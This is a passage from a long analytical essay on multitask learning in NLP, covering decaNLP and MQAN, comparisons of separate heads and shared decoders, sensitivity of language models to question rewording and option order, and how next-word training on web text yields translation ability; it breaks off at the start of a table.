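By 2019 the joint model had almost caught up. McCann and colleagues added word vectors from a translation model, which at first widened the gap to 25 points because they helped the separate networks more. Including more tasks in the first phase of training narrowed the gap somewhat. Finally, they trained the joint model on translation examples more often, and it scored 616.8, against 618.2 for the separate networks.

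This near-parity depends on relation extraction, where the joint model scored 47.0 and the separate network 27.0. Without that task, the joint model trails by 21.4 points. It was still behind on the same eight of the ten tasks. Its translation score had recovered to 21.4 with the extra training, but the separate network scored 28.2. The slides label only the joint model as tuned, so the separate networks may not have been tuned as much.

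Whether 616.8 counts as parity depends on the purpose. A company that wants one system with a high total would be almost as well off with the joint model, which needs a tenth of the parameters, but one that wants German translations would not. The total also doesn't show the most informative result about general skill, which is that one task with a close relative in the set gained a lot while most of the others lost a little.

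### Transfer to new data

McCann and colleagues also tested whether training on the ten tasks helps with tasks outside decaNLP. They fine-tuned the jointly trained MQAN on English-to-Czech translation and on named entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. On both, it needed fewer training steps and reached a better final score than a network that started from random parameters.

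Other tests used new datasets for tasks the model had already trained on. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is the predecessor of the inference dataset in decaNLP and has the same three labels. Without training on SNLI, the model labelled 62 per cent of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with about 70 per cent on the decaNLP inference data and 33 per cent for guessing. After fine-tuning on SNLI, it reached 87 per cent, two points more than a network trained on SNLI from scratch. The only reviews the model had trained on were film reviews, which it classified as positive or negative with about 86 per cent accuracy. It scored 82.1 per cent on Amazon reviews and 80.8 per cent on Yelp reviews.

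McCann and colleagues conclude from these results that the breadth of tasks encourages "generalization beyond what can be achieved by training for a single task". To test that, they would have needed to compare MQAN with a network trained on one related task, such as an MQAN trained only on film reviews and then tried on Amazon reviews. They report no such comparison. The Czech result has the same weakness, because one of the ten tasks was translation from English to German, and practice on that alone might have given the network most of its head start. The transfer results therefore show that MQAN learned something reusable, but not that it needed ten tasks to learn it.

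### Two readings of one table

McCann and colleagues wrote that MQAN did "nearly as well or better" on each task when trained jointly. They found this impressive because the joint network had no more parameters than each separate network, and they inferred that it had learned to pack or share its parameters efficiently. But in an appendix they acknowledged that "a gap still exists".

Gardner and colleagues looked at the same experiment and judged that joint training had hurt performance in most cases. They thought transfer between tasks was likely to succeed only when the tasks were very similar. Instead of posing every task as a question, they thought it more promising to share the part of the network that reads the text and give each task its own output layer, or head.

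Gardner and colleagues are right about the count of tasks. "Nearly as well" fairly describes the results for summarisation and sentiment, but not for translation, which lost more than a third of its score. The task that gained most, relation extraction, also fits their account because its questions closely resemble those in SQuAD. But decaNLP offers no evidence for their remedy of separate output heads, since none of the networks McCann and colleagues trained had them. The losses could come from the shared output format or from training on ten tasks at once.

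### Separate heads against a shared decoder

Mueller and colleagues ran the missing comparison in 2022. Every design used the encoder from a small version of T5, a text-to-text model pretrained on a large collection of web text. In the traditional design, each task has its own head on top of the shared encoder. A classification task gets a single layer that picks a label, a task with answers in the passage gets two layers that mark where the answer starts and ends, and a task such as translation gets a text decoder. In the text-to-text design, all tasks share one decoder that writes every answer as text. An intermediate design gives each task its own text decoder, which separates the effect of writing answers as text from the effect of sharing the decoder's parameters.

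They trained these models on nine of the ten decaNLP tasks, leaving out dialogue because its outputs did not suit the traditional design. They also used GLUE, a benchmark of English tasks that mostly involve classifying sentences or sentence pairs. Every score is an average over three training runs. They concluded that the two main designs show similar amounts of transfer, negative on GLUE and positive on decaNLP, and that text-to-text models are not inherently better at multitask learning.

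The averages in their main table do not all support this, because three of the four for separately trained models do not match the task scores beside them. Mueller and colleagues printed the same figures in the conference version of the paper. The averages recomputed from the task scores are below.

| Benchmark and design | Separate training, as printed | Separate training, recomputed | Joint training | Change, recomputed |
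|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, separate heads | 78.06 | 77.08 | 76.20 | −0.88 |
| GLUE, shared decoder | 77.55 | 74.53 | 75.55 | +1.02 |
| decaNLP, separate heads | 53.41 | 57.32 | 58.96 | +1.64 |
| decaNLP, shared decoder | 56.13 | 56.13 | 60.45 | +4.32 |

According to the printed averages, joint training lowers GLUE scores by about 2 points and raises decaNLP scores by 4 to 6 points, both with separate heads and with a shared decoder. In the recomputed averages, the change from joint training is more favorable with the shared decoder than with separate heads, by 1.9 points on GLUE and 2.7 on decaNLP. The same pattern appears when the GLUE experiment is repeated with a larger T5, where the recomputed average changes by −0.1 points with separate heads and +1.6 with the shared decoder.

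That advantage depends heavily on one task in each benchmark, though. On GLUE, the shared decoder's whole gain comes from one small entailment dataset, whose score rose from 59.3 to 68.5 when it was trained alongside a much larger dataset for the same task. The average of the other eight scores did not change. On decaNLP, the pronoun score rose from 27.4 to 47.6, which accounts for about half of the total gain. A score of 47.6 is no better than guessing between two names, so the model may only have learned to answer with one of the candidate names.

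The claim of similar transfer is much better supported for individual tasks. Of the 18 scores on the two benchmarks, 16 moved in the same direction in both designs. Scores for translation, summarisation and database queries fell in both, as they had with MQAN, though translation now lost less than 2 points. Relation extraction gained 10.9 points with separate heads and 11.9 with the shared decoder, close to the 12.4 it gained with MQAN. A shared encoder that reads the questions was evidently enough for this gain, without a shared decoder.

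So the corrected figures don't support the remedy that Gardner and colleagues proposed. Separate heads did not prevent negative transfer, and on average they benefited slightly less from joint training than the shared decoder did. The two designs' scores after joint training are close. Separate heads lead by 0.7 points on GLUE, mainly because T5 is poor at writing similarity ratings as text, and the shared decoder leads by 1.5 points on decaNLP.

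Pretraining made a larger difference than the choice between shared and separate decoders. When Mueller and colleagues reset the decoders to random parameters before joint training on decaNLP, the average score fell from about 60 to 49 with a shared decoder and from 57 to 38 with separate text decoders. Semantic role labelling, which has 6,414 training examples, scored 56.1 with a shared decoder that had been reset and 2.8 with a separate one. Sharing therefore helps a small task most when the network has not been pretrained to generate text. This was true of MQAN in 2018, whose only pretrained component was a table of word vectors.

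### Conflict between gradients

A common explanation for negative transfer is that the tasks need conflicting changes to the shared parameters. For each task, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on that task's error. A joint training step uses the sum of the tasks' gradients. Suppose a step for translation alone would raise a parameter by 3 units, and a step for database queries alone would lower it by 2. The joint step raises it by 1, which helps translation less than its own step would and makes database queries worse.

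Mueller and colleagues measured two kinds of conflict. For directional conflict, they scaled each task's gradient gₖ to length 1, averaged the K results and took the squared length of the average:

C_dir = ‖(1/K) ∑ gₖ/‖gₖ‖‖² − 1/K.

For two tasks this is 1/2 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1/2 when they are opposed, so a lower value means more conflict. Magnitude conflict measures how unequal the gradients are in size:

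C_mg = (1/K) ∑ (‖gₖ‖² − ‖g‖²)²,

where g is the joint gradient. They divided this by the average gradient size so that they could compare models. When one task's gradient is much longer than the rest, the joint step goes almost entirely that task's way.

Directional conflict in the encoder grew during training and then levelled off at similar values in all the designs. Magnitude conflict differed between designs. It was lower with separate heads than with the shared decoder early in training on GLUE, but higher on decaNLP. The recomputed averages favour the shared decoder on both benchmarks, so neither measure predicts which design gains more. Mueller and colleagues also found that conflict, particularly in magnitude, rarely predicted negative transfer. The explanation may still be right in some form, but these two measures do not capture it.

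They also varied how they indicated the GLUE task to the shared decoder. Some models received no indication, others received a fixed label such as "cola sentence:", and a third group received descriptions in ordinary English, chosen at random for each example from four to seven wordings per task. The average was 69.7 with no indication, 75.6 with labels and 73.7 with descriptions, compared with 74.5 for separately trained models. (The printed average for no indication, 50.99, repeats the score of the last task.) Without an indication, the sentiment score hardly fell, since film reviews look like nothing else in GLUE. The largest drops were in sentence-pair tasks that are easy to mistake for one another.

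A model trained on a handful of tasks therefore needs to be told which one it is doing, but a meaningless label is enough, and plain English descriptions lowered the average by about 2 points. This counts against the hope that related descriptions would help a model connect related tasks. However, the descriptions were both more meaningful and more varied than the labels, so the test can't show which difference lowered the scores. Using one fixed description per task would have separated the two. Mueller and colleagues also caution that nine tasks may be too few for a model to learn to use descriptions, and that varied wordings can help with new tasks even when they lower scores on the training tasks.

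### Interference in large models

The same question arises again with large language models, which developers now train on mathematics, programming and other skills after pretraining. They mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

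Fine-tuning a model on one task still tends to lower its scores on others. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this was generally true across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation, in Qwen and Llama models. The loss was larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal components.

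The training method also affects whether training on one subject hurts performance on others. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic or programming. Supervised fine-tuning on one subject lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 5.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 2.3. The logic score fell from 31 to 10 after supervised training on science but did not change after reinforcement learning on science.

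Their figures also allow a comparison like the one for MQAN, between one model trained on a mixture of the four subjects and four specialists, each tested on its own subject. The mixed model again did slightly worse, averaging 43.4 against the specialists' 44.7 with supervised fine-tuning, and 45.3 against 47.5 with reinforcement learning. But when the model learned the subjects one after another, it averaged 49 with reinforcement learning, which beat the specialists, and 33 with supervised fine-tuning.

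Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method changes the parameters. The changes from reinforcement learning were more than a hundred times smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning, and the changes for different subjects were almost exactly at right angles to each other. The changes from supervised fine-tuning overlapped, and some were opposed. Overlap alone is a doubtful explanation, because gradients that point the same way are in agreement by the measure Mueller and colleagues used. The opposed changes, or the size of the changes, seem more likely causes.

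Tasks still have gradients of unequal size under reinforcement learning. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that the squared length of the gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics problems. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, which is like training on arithmetic with a learning rate 5.7 times as high. The tasks with large gradients did not improve more than the rest, and sampling them more often lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. Wu and colleagues did not train a separate model for each task, so their results show that some tasks dominate joint training but not how much the others lose.

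In at least one recent comparison, the joint model scored higher on average. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) started with a 4-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, in mathematics, programming, science, following instructions and using software tools, and one joint model on all five areas. The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of nine benchmarks and averaged 61.2 against the specialists' 60.2, with about two thirds of the computing time. It scored about 2 points lower than the specialist on each of the two programming benchmarks. Developers have not settled on one approach. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained on their subjects together, while GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash were made by training specialists and then merging them.

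The joint model had a weakness that the nine benchmarks did not measure. The researchers asked each model to read its own reasoning and judge whether its answer was correct. The joint model scored 58.1 on this test, compared with 77.0 to 91.1 for the five specialists and 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning.

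## Did the model understand the questions or only recognise them?

MQAN may have learned what its questions mean, or it may only have memorised each fixed question as a code for its task. Its scores on the original questions would be the same in both cases, so we need either an argument about what the task requires or an experiment that changes the question to tell which is true.

### Replacing the question with a number

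Gardner and colleagues treat question answering as a format rather than a task, and claim that the format is useful mainly when working out what the question means is part of the problem. Their test is whether a researcher could replace every question in a dataset with a number without changing the nature of the task. If so, a system does not need to understand the questions, and another format would usually work better.

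A fixed question such as "What's the sentiment?" can't show whether a system understands it, because the system could treat the whole question as a number. It could treat a template such as "When was [PERSON] born?" as a number and a name. Writing several versions of each template doesn't help, because a system can memorise which versions belong together. Computer-generated questions can still test understanding if they combine many parts in many ways, because a system that learned a separate number for each combination would need far more training examples than one that learned the parts.

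Gardner and colleagues discuss only some of the decaNLP tasks. The table below extends their test to all ten.

| Task | What could replace the question | Does the network need to understand the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, summarisation, sentiment, dialogue, database queries | One number for each task | No |
| Inference | A number and the hypothesis | Only the hypothesis, which every inference system has to read |
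| Pronoun resolution | A number, the two names and a mark on the pronoun | Hardly |
| Semantic role labelling | A number for the type of question, and the verb | Borderline |
| Relation extraction | A number for the relation, and a name | Yes, for relations absent from training |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | Nothing simpler than the question | Yes |

Pronoun resolution depends less on its questions than it seems to. In "Joan made sure to thank Susan for the help she had given", the question "Who had given help?" only picks out the word "she", and marking that word would work as well. Relation extraction depends on its questions more, because the test questions concern relations that were not in the training data. A network could learn that relation 17 means "educated at", but a new number would give it no information about a new relation. Gardner and colleagues accept this kind of transfer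 between closely related tasks as a good use of the question-answering format.

Joint training also improved relation extraction and semantic role labelling in all four network designs that McCann and colleagues compared. The networks may have learned something about reading questions from SQuAD, but they could equally have learned to find phrases in a passage. For the tasks with fixed questions, the test result is consistent with Mueller and colleagues' finding on GLUE that meaningless labels worked at least as well as descriptions.

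The test examines what a task requires, so it cannot show what a given network has learned. A network might learn what "summary" means even though a number identifying the task would have been enough.

### New labels for the same question

McCann and colleagues worded tasks as questions in the hope that a model could take on new tasks from a description, and they tested this with the sentiment question. After training, they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "happy" and "angry", and in another test with "supportive" and "unsupportive". They report only a small loss in performance. Their model, MQAN, usually copies its answer to this question from the question itself, so it could return labels it had never used for sentiment in training. They took the result as a sign that such models can generalise to unseen classes.

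A simpler explanation is that MQAN relied on the order of the two labels, which was the same throughout training. It could have learned to copy the earlier label for a bad review and the later one for a good review, whatever the words were. Replacing each label with another word leaves the positions unchanged, so a network that did this would pass the test without connecting "happy" with a good review. Swapping "positive" and "negative" would distinguish the two explanations, because the labels would keep their meanings but change places.

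### Rewording the questions

Hudson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Ask me in your own words*, tested this along with many other changes of wording. They gave crowd workers a description of each task and asked for five rewordings of its question. They rejected about a quarter of the submissions, mostly because the meaning had changed, and collected 100 rewordings for each of seven tasks. They excluded SQuAD, semantic roles and relation extraction because the questions in those tasks already differ from example to example. For inference and pronouns, the workers reworded the template around the hypothesis or the names. The researchers put 70 of each task's rewordings in a training set and 30 in a test set.

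The table gives scores for the MQAN that trained on SQuAD first, the same network after training on the 70 rewordings, and T5.

| Task | MQAN, original questions | MQAN, reworded | MQAN trained on rewordings, reworded | T5, original questions | T5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.7 | 2.8 | 14.4 | 31.8 | 25.6 |
| Summarisation | 24.6 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 31.9 | 22.7 |
| Inference | 69.2 | 43.4 | 69.9 | 76.8 | 73.3 |
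| Sentiment analysis | 86.4 | 23.4 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Dialogue | 84.1 | 71.2 | 78.5 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Database queries | 58.7 | 55.8 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Pronoun resolution | 48.4 | 40.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 | 44.2 |
| Total | 385.1 | 245.0 | 370.9 | 430.8 | 388.7 |

MQAN lost 140 of its 385 points when the questions were reworded. Its sentiment accuracy fell by 63 points to 23.4, far below the 50 or so that guessing would give, so it must often have returned the opposite label or something that was not a label. Word order was the main cause. In 73 per cent of the reworded sentiment questions, the workers had changed the order of some element, usually the two labels. When Hudson and Al Moubayed restored the original label order but kept the rest of the rewording, accuracy rose to 61.6, recovering 38 of the 63 points lost. On inference, MQAN scored 38.7 points lower on average on rewordings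 that changed the order than on the others.

This makes the happy/angry result much weaker evidence of understanding. MQAN had learned, at least in part, where in the question to find its answer. But position does not explain the whole drop, because the score was still 25 points lower after the labels were back in place.

MQAN also sometimes confused writing database queries in SQL with translating into German. McCann and colleagues print the German and SQL instructions in the same form, "What is the translation from English to…", but Hudson and Al Moubayed describe the German one as a command, "Translate from English to German". They found that MQAN did especially badly on these two tasks when a rewording turned a question into a command or a command into a question, and that it then answered some SQL requests with German words. It had apparently learned to tell the tasks apart by the form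 of the sentence, and relied too little on the words "German" and "SQL".

The earlier finding that MQAN does not mix up its tasks therefore holds only for the question wording it was trained on. When the questions were reworded, MQAN shifted towards the wrong source of words on three types of task. It copied less from the question on classification, copied more from the context on translation, and took more words from its vocabulary on database queries.

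The size of the loss may also depend on how clearly the context identifies the task. Database queries lost only 5 per cent of their score and dialogue 15 per cent, while summarisation lost 66 per cent and translation 80 per cent. Column names in the context identify a database query, but a paragraph of plain English could be meant for translation or summarisation. Hudson and Al Moubayed did not test this explanation.

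### Training on varied questions

To fix MQAN, Hudson and Al Moubayed replaced the fixed question in each training example with one of the 70 rewordings, chosen at random. The total on the 30 unseen rewordings rose from 245.0 to 370.9. The total on the original questions also rose slightly, from 385.1 to 392.6, with the largest gain on database queries. Only pronoun resolution did not improve on reworded questions, and its score was already no better than guessing. The design of the network had not changed, so most of the weakness came from the fixed training questions.

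It is less clear that the retrained network understands its questions. Gardner and colleagues' objection to multiple versions of a template also applies here. With 70 wordings for each task, a network can learn to sort questions into seven groups by words such as "summary" or "German", and a new wording will usually contain one of them. This is more robust than memorising one sentence, but it would not help with an eighth task. A stricter test would use familiar words to ask for something different.

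General practice with paraphrases did not have the same effect. In one experiment, Hudson and Al Moubayed added a task in which MQAN had to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing, such as "How do you start a bakery?" and "How can one start a bakery business?". MQAN learned this task well, with an F1 score of 85.7, but its total score on reworded questions fell to 172.1. Paraphrase detection was one more task with its own question and two labels, and what MQAN learned from it did not carry over to the questions for the other tasks.

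In another experiment, MQAN learned to write paraphrases. Its total score on reworded questions rose to 268.4, even though the study's text describes both additions as harmful. The whole rise came from the sentiment task, where the score went from 23.4 to 72.7. The other six tasks lost a combined 26 points, so this is hardly evidence of a general skill with paraphrases either.

### What pretraining added

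T5 lost 42 points on the reworded questions, less than a third of MQAN's loss. Its sentiment accuracy fell by only 1.3 points on the rewordings that lowered MQAN's by 63, and changes of order no longer caused the largest losses. T5 had trained on the same fixed questions for these tasks, so it could not have learned from them that "positive or negative" means the same as "negative or positive". It most likely learned this from the web text used in pretraining, where such words occur in every order. But T5 also has a different architecture from MQAN, so isolating the effect of pretraining would have required a comparison with a T5 trained on decaNLP from random parameters.

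T5's prior knowledge was incomplete, and it still lost 9 to 11 points on each of summarisation, dialogue and pronoun resolution when questions were reworded. Training on the rewordings raised its total on reworded questions to 403.2 but lowered its total on the original ones from 430.8 to 412.4, whereas MQAN had improved without such a drop.

### Sensitivity to wording and failure to understand

A rewording test checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question's wording changes but its meaning does not. Understanding also requires a different answer when the meaning changes, and a model can meet one of these requirements while failing the other. For example, a network that ignored the question and recognised every task from its context would pass any rewording test. Failing such a test doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, since a person who stumbles over an oddly phrased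 question may still know the language well.

In 2021 Webson and Pavlick tested the effect of meaning by giving language models misleading and irrelevant instructions. A model that does a task equally well with an instruction about something else is not relying on what the instruction means. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, cite this work as evidence that models may not take their instructions literally. Changing the meaning tests understanding more directly than rewording does, but it requires carefully chosen wrong meanings. Rewording is easier to do on a large scale because the right answers stay the same, and it has become a common way to test newer models.

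### How far wording moves newer models

Some of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 different prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, by the probability it gave to each option, its accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation across templates of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model judged whether the written answers were right.

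Human annotators then checked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27 per cent, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others even when the scoring was sound, though the template may not have caused the difference.

When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering, accuracy on science questions seemed to fall from above 70 per cent to below 20. They found that this was largely because their scoring program looked for the answer letter in the wrong place. They also found real losses when they tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on film reviews, the task on which MQAN had lost most. Moving the instruction away from the review lowered accuracy by 6 to 45 points, with Mistral-7B falling from 88.4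 to 43.4 per cent. The same change had little effect on longer reasoning questions. They suggest, but did not test, that a single sentence far from its instruction looks as much like text to continue as text to classify.

Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to rewording. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no clear link between size and sensitivity among ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points and that of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, by 5.66 points. Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost at most 1.2 points. Changes to single words, such as typos and odd spacing, lowered the scores of all eight models by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Each figure comes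 from a single run per condition, so it includes any random variation between runs of the same prompt. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models lost accuracy on paraphrased questions but largely kept their order. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, however, a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases, although a swap between two closely matched models is enough to count.

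The wording of the prompt hardly affected the scores of the strongest models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026). Ku tested eight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt contained little more than the question, another prescribed a method of analysis, and a third asked for only the letter of the answer. The five best models scored between 96.5 and 98.8 per cent with every prompt. Scores this close to 100 leave little room for wording to make a difference, so harder questions might have revealed a larger effect.

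An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reports that one wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54 per cent of the variability came from the combination of a particular wording and example. Fine-tuning on several wordings raised average accuracy but did not reliably make individual answers more stable, possibly because the wordings conflict during training. For 57 per cent of the parameters, at least two wordings of the same prompt pushed the parameter in opposite directions. Methods that resolved these conflicts nearly halved the variation per example in fully fine-tuned models.

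### The order of the options

Researchers still routinely vary the order of the labels, which misled MQAN. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites 2023 work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 per cent when they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how the position of the correct option affects scores on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options each. They put the correct option first in every question, then second, and so on, and compared the best and worst of the four scores. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2.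 Larger models did not always have smaller gaps. When answering directly, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had a larger gap than one with 8 billion.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 difficult questions presented in eight different orders. Each of the six general language models varied in accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.6 points, but many more individual answers changed. When the options were reversed, GPT-6.1-sol got 56 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and 62 right that it had missed, a net gain of six. It also switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions.

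To find out how much of this came from the order, Song and colleagues also asked every question eight times without changing anything. GPT-6.1-sol still changed its answer at least once on 18 per cent of the questions. Across the six models, reordering raised the share of questions with changed answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points compared with repeating the questions unchanged, so most of the changes were random variation.

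The models were also much steadier on questions they could answer. Of 487 questions that every model in the main comparison got right at first, GPT-6.1-sol answered 98.4 per cent correctly in all eight orders, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 96.1 per cent. GLM-5.3-Flash answered 69.6 per cent, but its answers varied a great deal even when the order stayed the same. MQAN made a different kind of error, since swapping two labels could reverse its classification of reviews it had got right. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka guessed that order matters when a model is uncertain between its two or three best options. Such a model may have understood the question without being able to pick the right answer.

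## Why might predicting the next word teach a model to translate or summarise?

Radford and colleagues had a practical reason for not training GPT-2 on a larger version of decaNLP. They counted each pairing of a dataset with a training objective as one example of a task. By that count, the two most ambitious multitask projects had 10 examples (decaNLP) and 17, but machine learning systems usually need hundreds or thousands to generalise well. Building that many labelled datasets by hand would be very hard, so they hoped that ordinary text already contained the tasks.

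### The supervised loss is part of the next-word loss

Take a translation example written as one sequence: "translate to french, the house is red, la maison est rouge". Call the instruction t, the English x and the French y. The rule that splits the probability of a text into a product of next-word probabilities gives

−log p(t, x, y) = −log p(t) − log p(x | t) − log p(y | t, x).

The left side is a language model's loss on the whole sequence, a sum of eleven terms, one for each word. A supervised translation system trains only on the last part, −log p(y | t, x), which is the sum of the four terms for the French words. The supervised loss is therefore the next-word loss on the output words alone.

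At any point in a text, let q(w) be the true probability that the word w comes next, and p(w) the model's probability for it. The average loss at that point is

−∑ q(w) log p(w) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the next word is, and no model can change it. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A model that matches the true probabilities everywhere therefore has the lowest possible loss on all eleven words, including the four French ones. Radford and colleagues also concluded that a model that is optimal at next-word prediction is optimal on the supervised task. The converse is false, since a perfect translator need not be able to predict which English sentence follows the instruction.

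### From the minimum to real training

The argument applies only to a model whose loss has reached its minimum, and GPT-2's had not. Its loss on unseen web pages was still falling with more training, and Radford and colleagues concluded that all four sizes of the model underfitted the data.

Unless a model has reached the minimum possible loss, a lower next-word loss does not guarantee better translation. Suppose one model has a loss of 22 on the instruction and the English and 8 on the French, while another has 18 and 12. Both total 30, so they are equally good language models, but the first is the better translator because it predicts the French better. If a model has too little capacity to predict everything well, training will also make its translation worse when this lowers the loss on the English by more than it raises the loss on the French.

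Radford and colleagues trained models to predict the next word in sequences laid out as tasks, a set-up they called "toy-ish". They reported, without giving figures, that sufficiently large models learned several tasks at once, but that "learning is much slower than in explicitly supervised approaches". One likely cause is that most of the loss comes from words outside the answer, especially in summarisation, where a long article precedes a short summary.

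Web text raises a different problem, because a model that minimises the loss on web text would not also minimise the loss on translation. A perfect model of the web would predict whatever people write next. After an instruction to translate a sentence, that might be the translation, the next exercise in a textbook or a complaint about homework, so the model would translate only some of the time. If an instruction never occurs in the training text, the loss does not constrain how the model responds to it. For web pages, the argument must therefore also assume that people often demonstrate tasks in a form a model can recognise.

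### Demonstrations on ordinary web pages

Radford and colleagues speculated that a language model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in ordinary text, because doing so would help it predict the text.

The GPT-2 paper illustrates this with French phrases from English web pages. One page quotes a Canadian election candidate's post, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", followed by "which translates as" and the English version, "Lie lie and something will always remain". A model that knows some French can predict those last words much better than one that does not, so next-word training rewards it for translating. Another page explains the inscription "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" as "Patented without government warranty". The demonstrations are not always reliable. A third page gives the incorrect French "As-tu aller au cinéma?"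 for "Did you go to the movies?"

Radford and colleagues built a dataset called WebText to collect as many kinds of demonstration as possible. The Common Crawl archive was far larger, but much of its text was unintelligible. An earlier project had dealt with this by keeping only the documents most similar to its test, but Radford and colleagues did not want to choose the tasks in advance. They instead took pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least 3 "karma", a score based on other users' votes. This gave 45 million links. After removing duplicates, some low-quality text and all of Wikipedia, which many test datasets draw on, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

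GPT-2's developers had also removed non-English pages from WebText, its training data, so they were surprised that it could translate at all. A language detector found only 10 MB of French in WebText, about 0.025 per cent of the total and roughly 1/500 of the amount used in earlier work on translation without parallel texts. The detector may have missed short French phrases inside English pages, so the real amount could be larger.

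The training data contains so little French that, if French and English are about equally hard to predict, cutting the loss on English by 0.1 per cent lowers the total loss four times as much as predicting every French word perfectly. A small model would therefore gain almost nothing by learning French. A larger one has room to learn rarer patterns, which fits the emphasis that Radford and colleagues placed on capacity.

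### Socher's "No"

Socher took the opposite view in his lecture on the work with McCann and colleagues. He answered "No" to whether a single unsupervised task could solve everything, because, he said, language "clearly requires supervision in nature". The schedule of the Stanford course *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning* dates the lecture to 5 March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-2 in February. He may have written the slide earlier, because CAIDA's *AI & Fundamentals* (2019), an event listing at the University of British Columbia, includes a talk by him on decaNLP on 31 January.

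A French sentence followed by "which translates as" and its English version is effectively a labelled example, since a person supplied the right answer. Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's training unsupervised because nobody had labelled the data for training, but some of the data included such examples anyway. If learning to translate depends on them, Socher was right that language needs supervision, and Radford and colleagues were right that nobody has to collect it on purpose.

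### Removing the translations

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster looked for such passages in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They divided the data into stretches of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) and used a program to label the language of each token. English appeared with one of 44 other languages in 1.4 per cent of the stretches, and 0.34 per cent of all stretches contained at least one sentence with its translation. The data held more than 30 million translated pairs, and Google had not included any of them deliberately. The pairs were good enough that a conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English ones scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number from a standard dataset.

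They then trained small versions of PaLM with and without the translations, which made up 0.5 per cent of the training examples, and replaced the ones they removed with other bilingual text. Removing the translations lowered the score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English by 40 per cent in the model with 1 billion parameters and by 10 per cent in the one with 8 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on text labelled as English scored 17.3 BLEU without examples in the prompt, compared with 24.0 for the model trained on everything. It could have learned from foreign text the labelling program missed, or from the many words these languages share with English. Larger models evidently need fewer explicit translations, but the experiment cannot show whether they could do without any.

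*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated translations from other bilingual text. The models were trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). About 2 per cent of the documents were bilingual, and only 14 per cent of those were translations, such as thesis abstracts in two languages, dictionary entries and Airbnb listings. Most of the rest switched between languages without being translations. Removing all bilingual documents cut the translation score by more than half, and putting back only the translations restored nearly all of it. Putting back only the documents that switched languages raised the score from 9.8 to only 12.4.

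In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models on the same sentences and changed only their arrangement. One model's training text placed each English sentence next to its Indonesian or Chinese translation. Another's had the English sentences shuffled, which separated them from their translations.

| Study | Parameters | Change to the training text | BLEU before | BLEU after |
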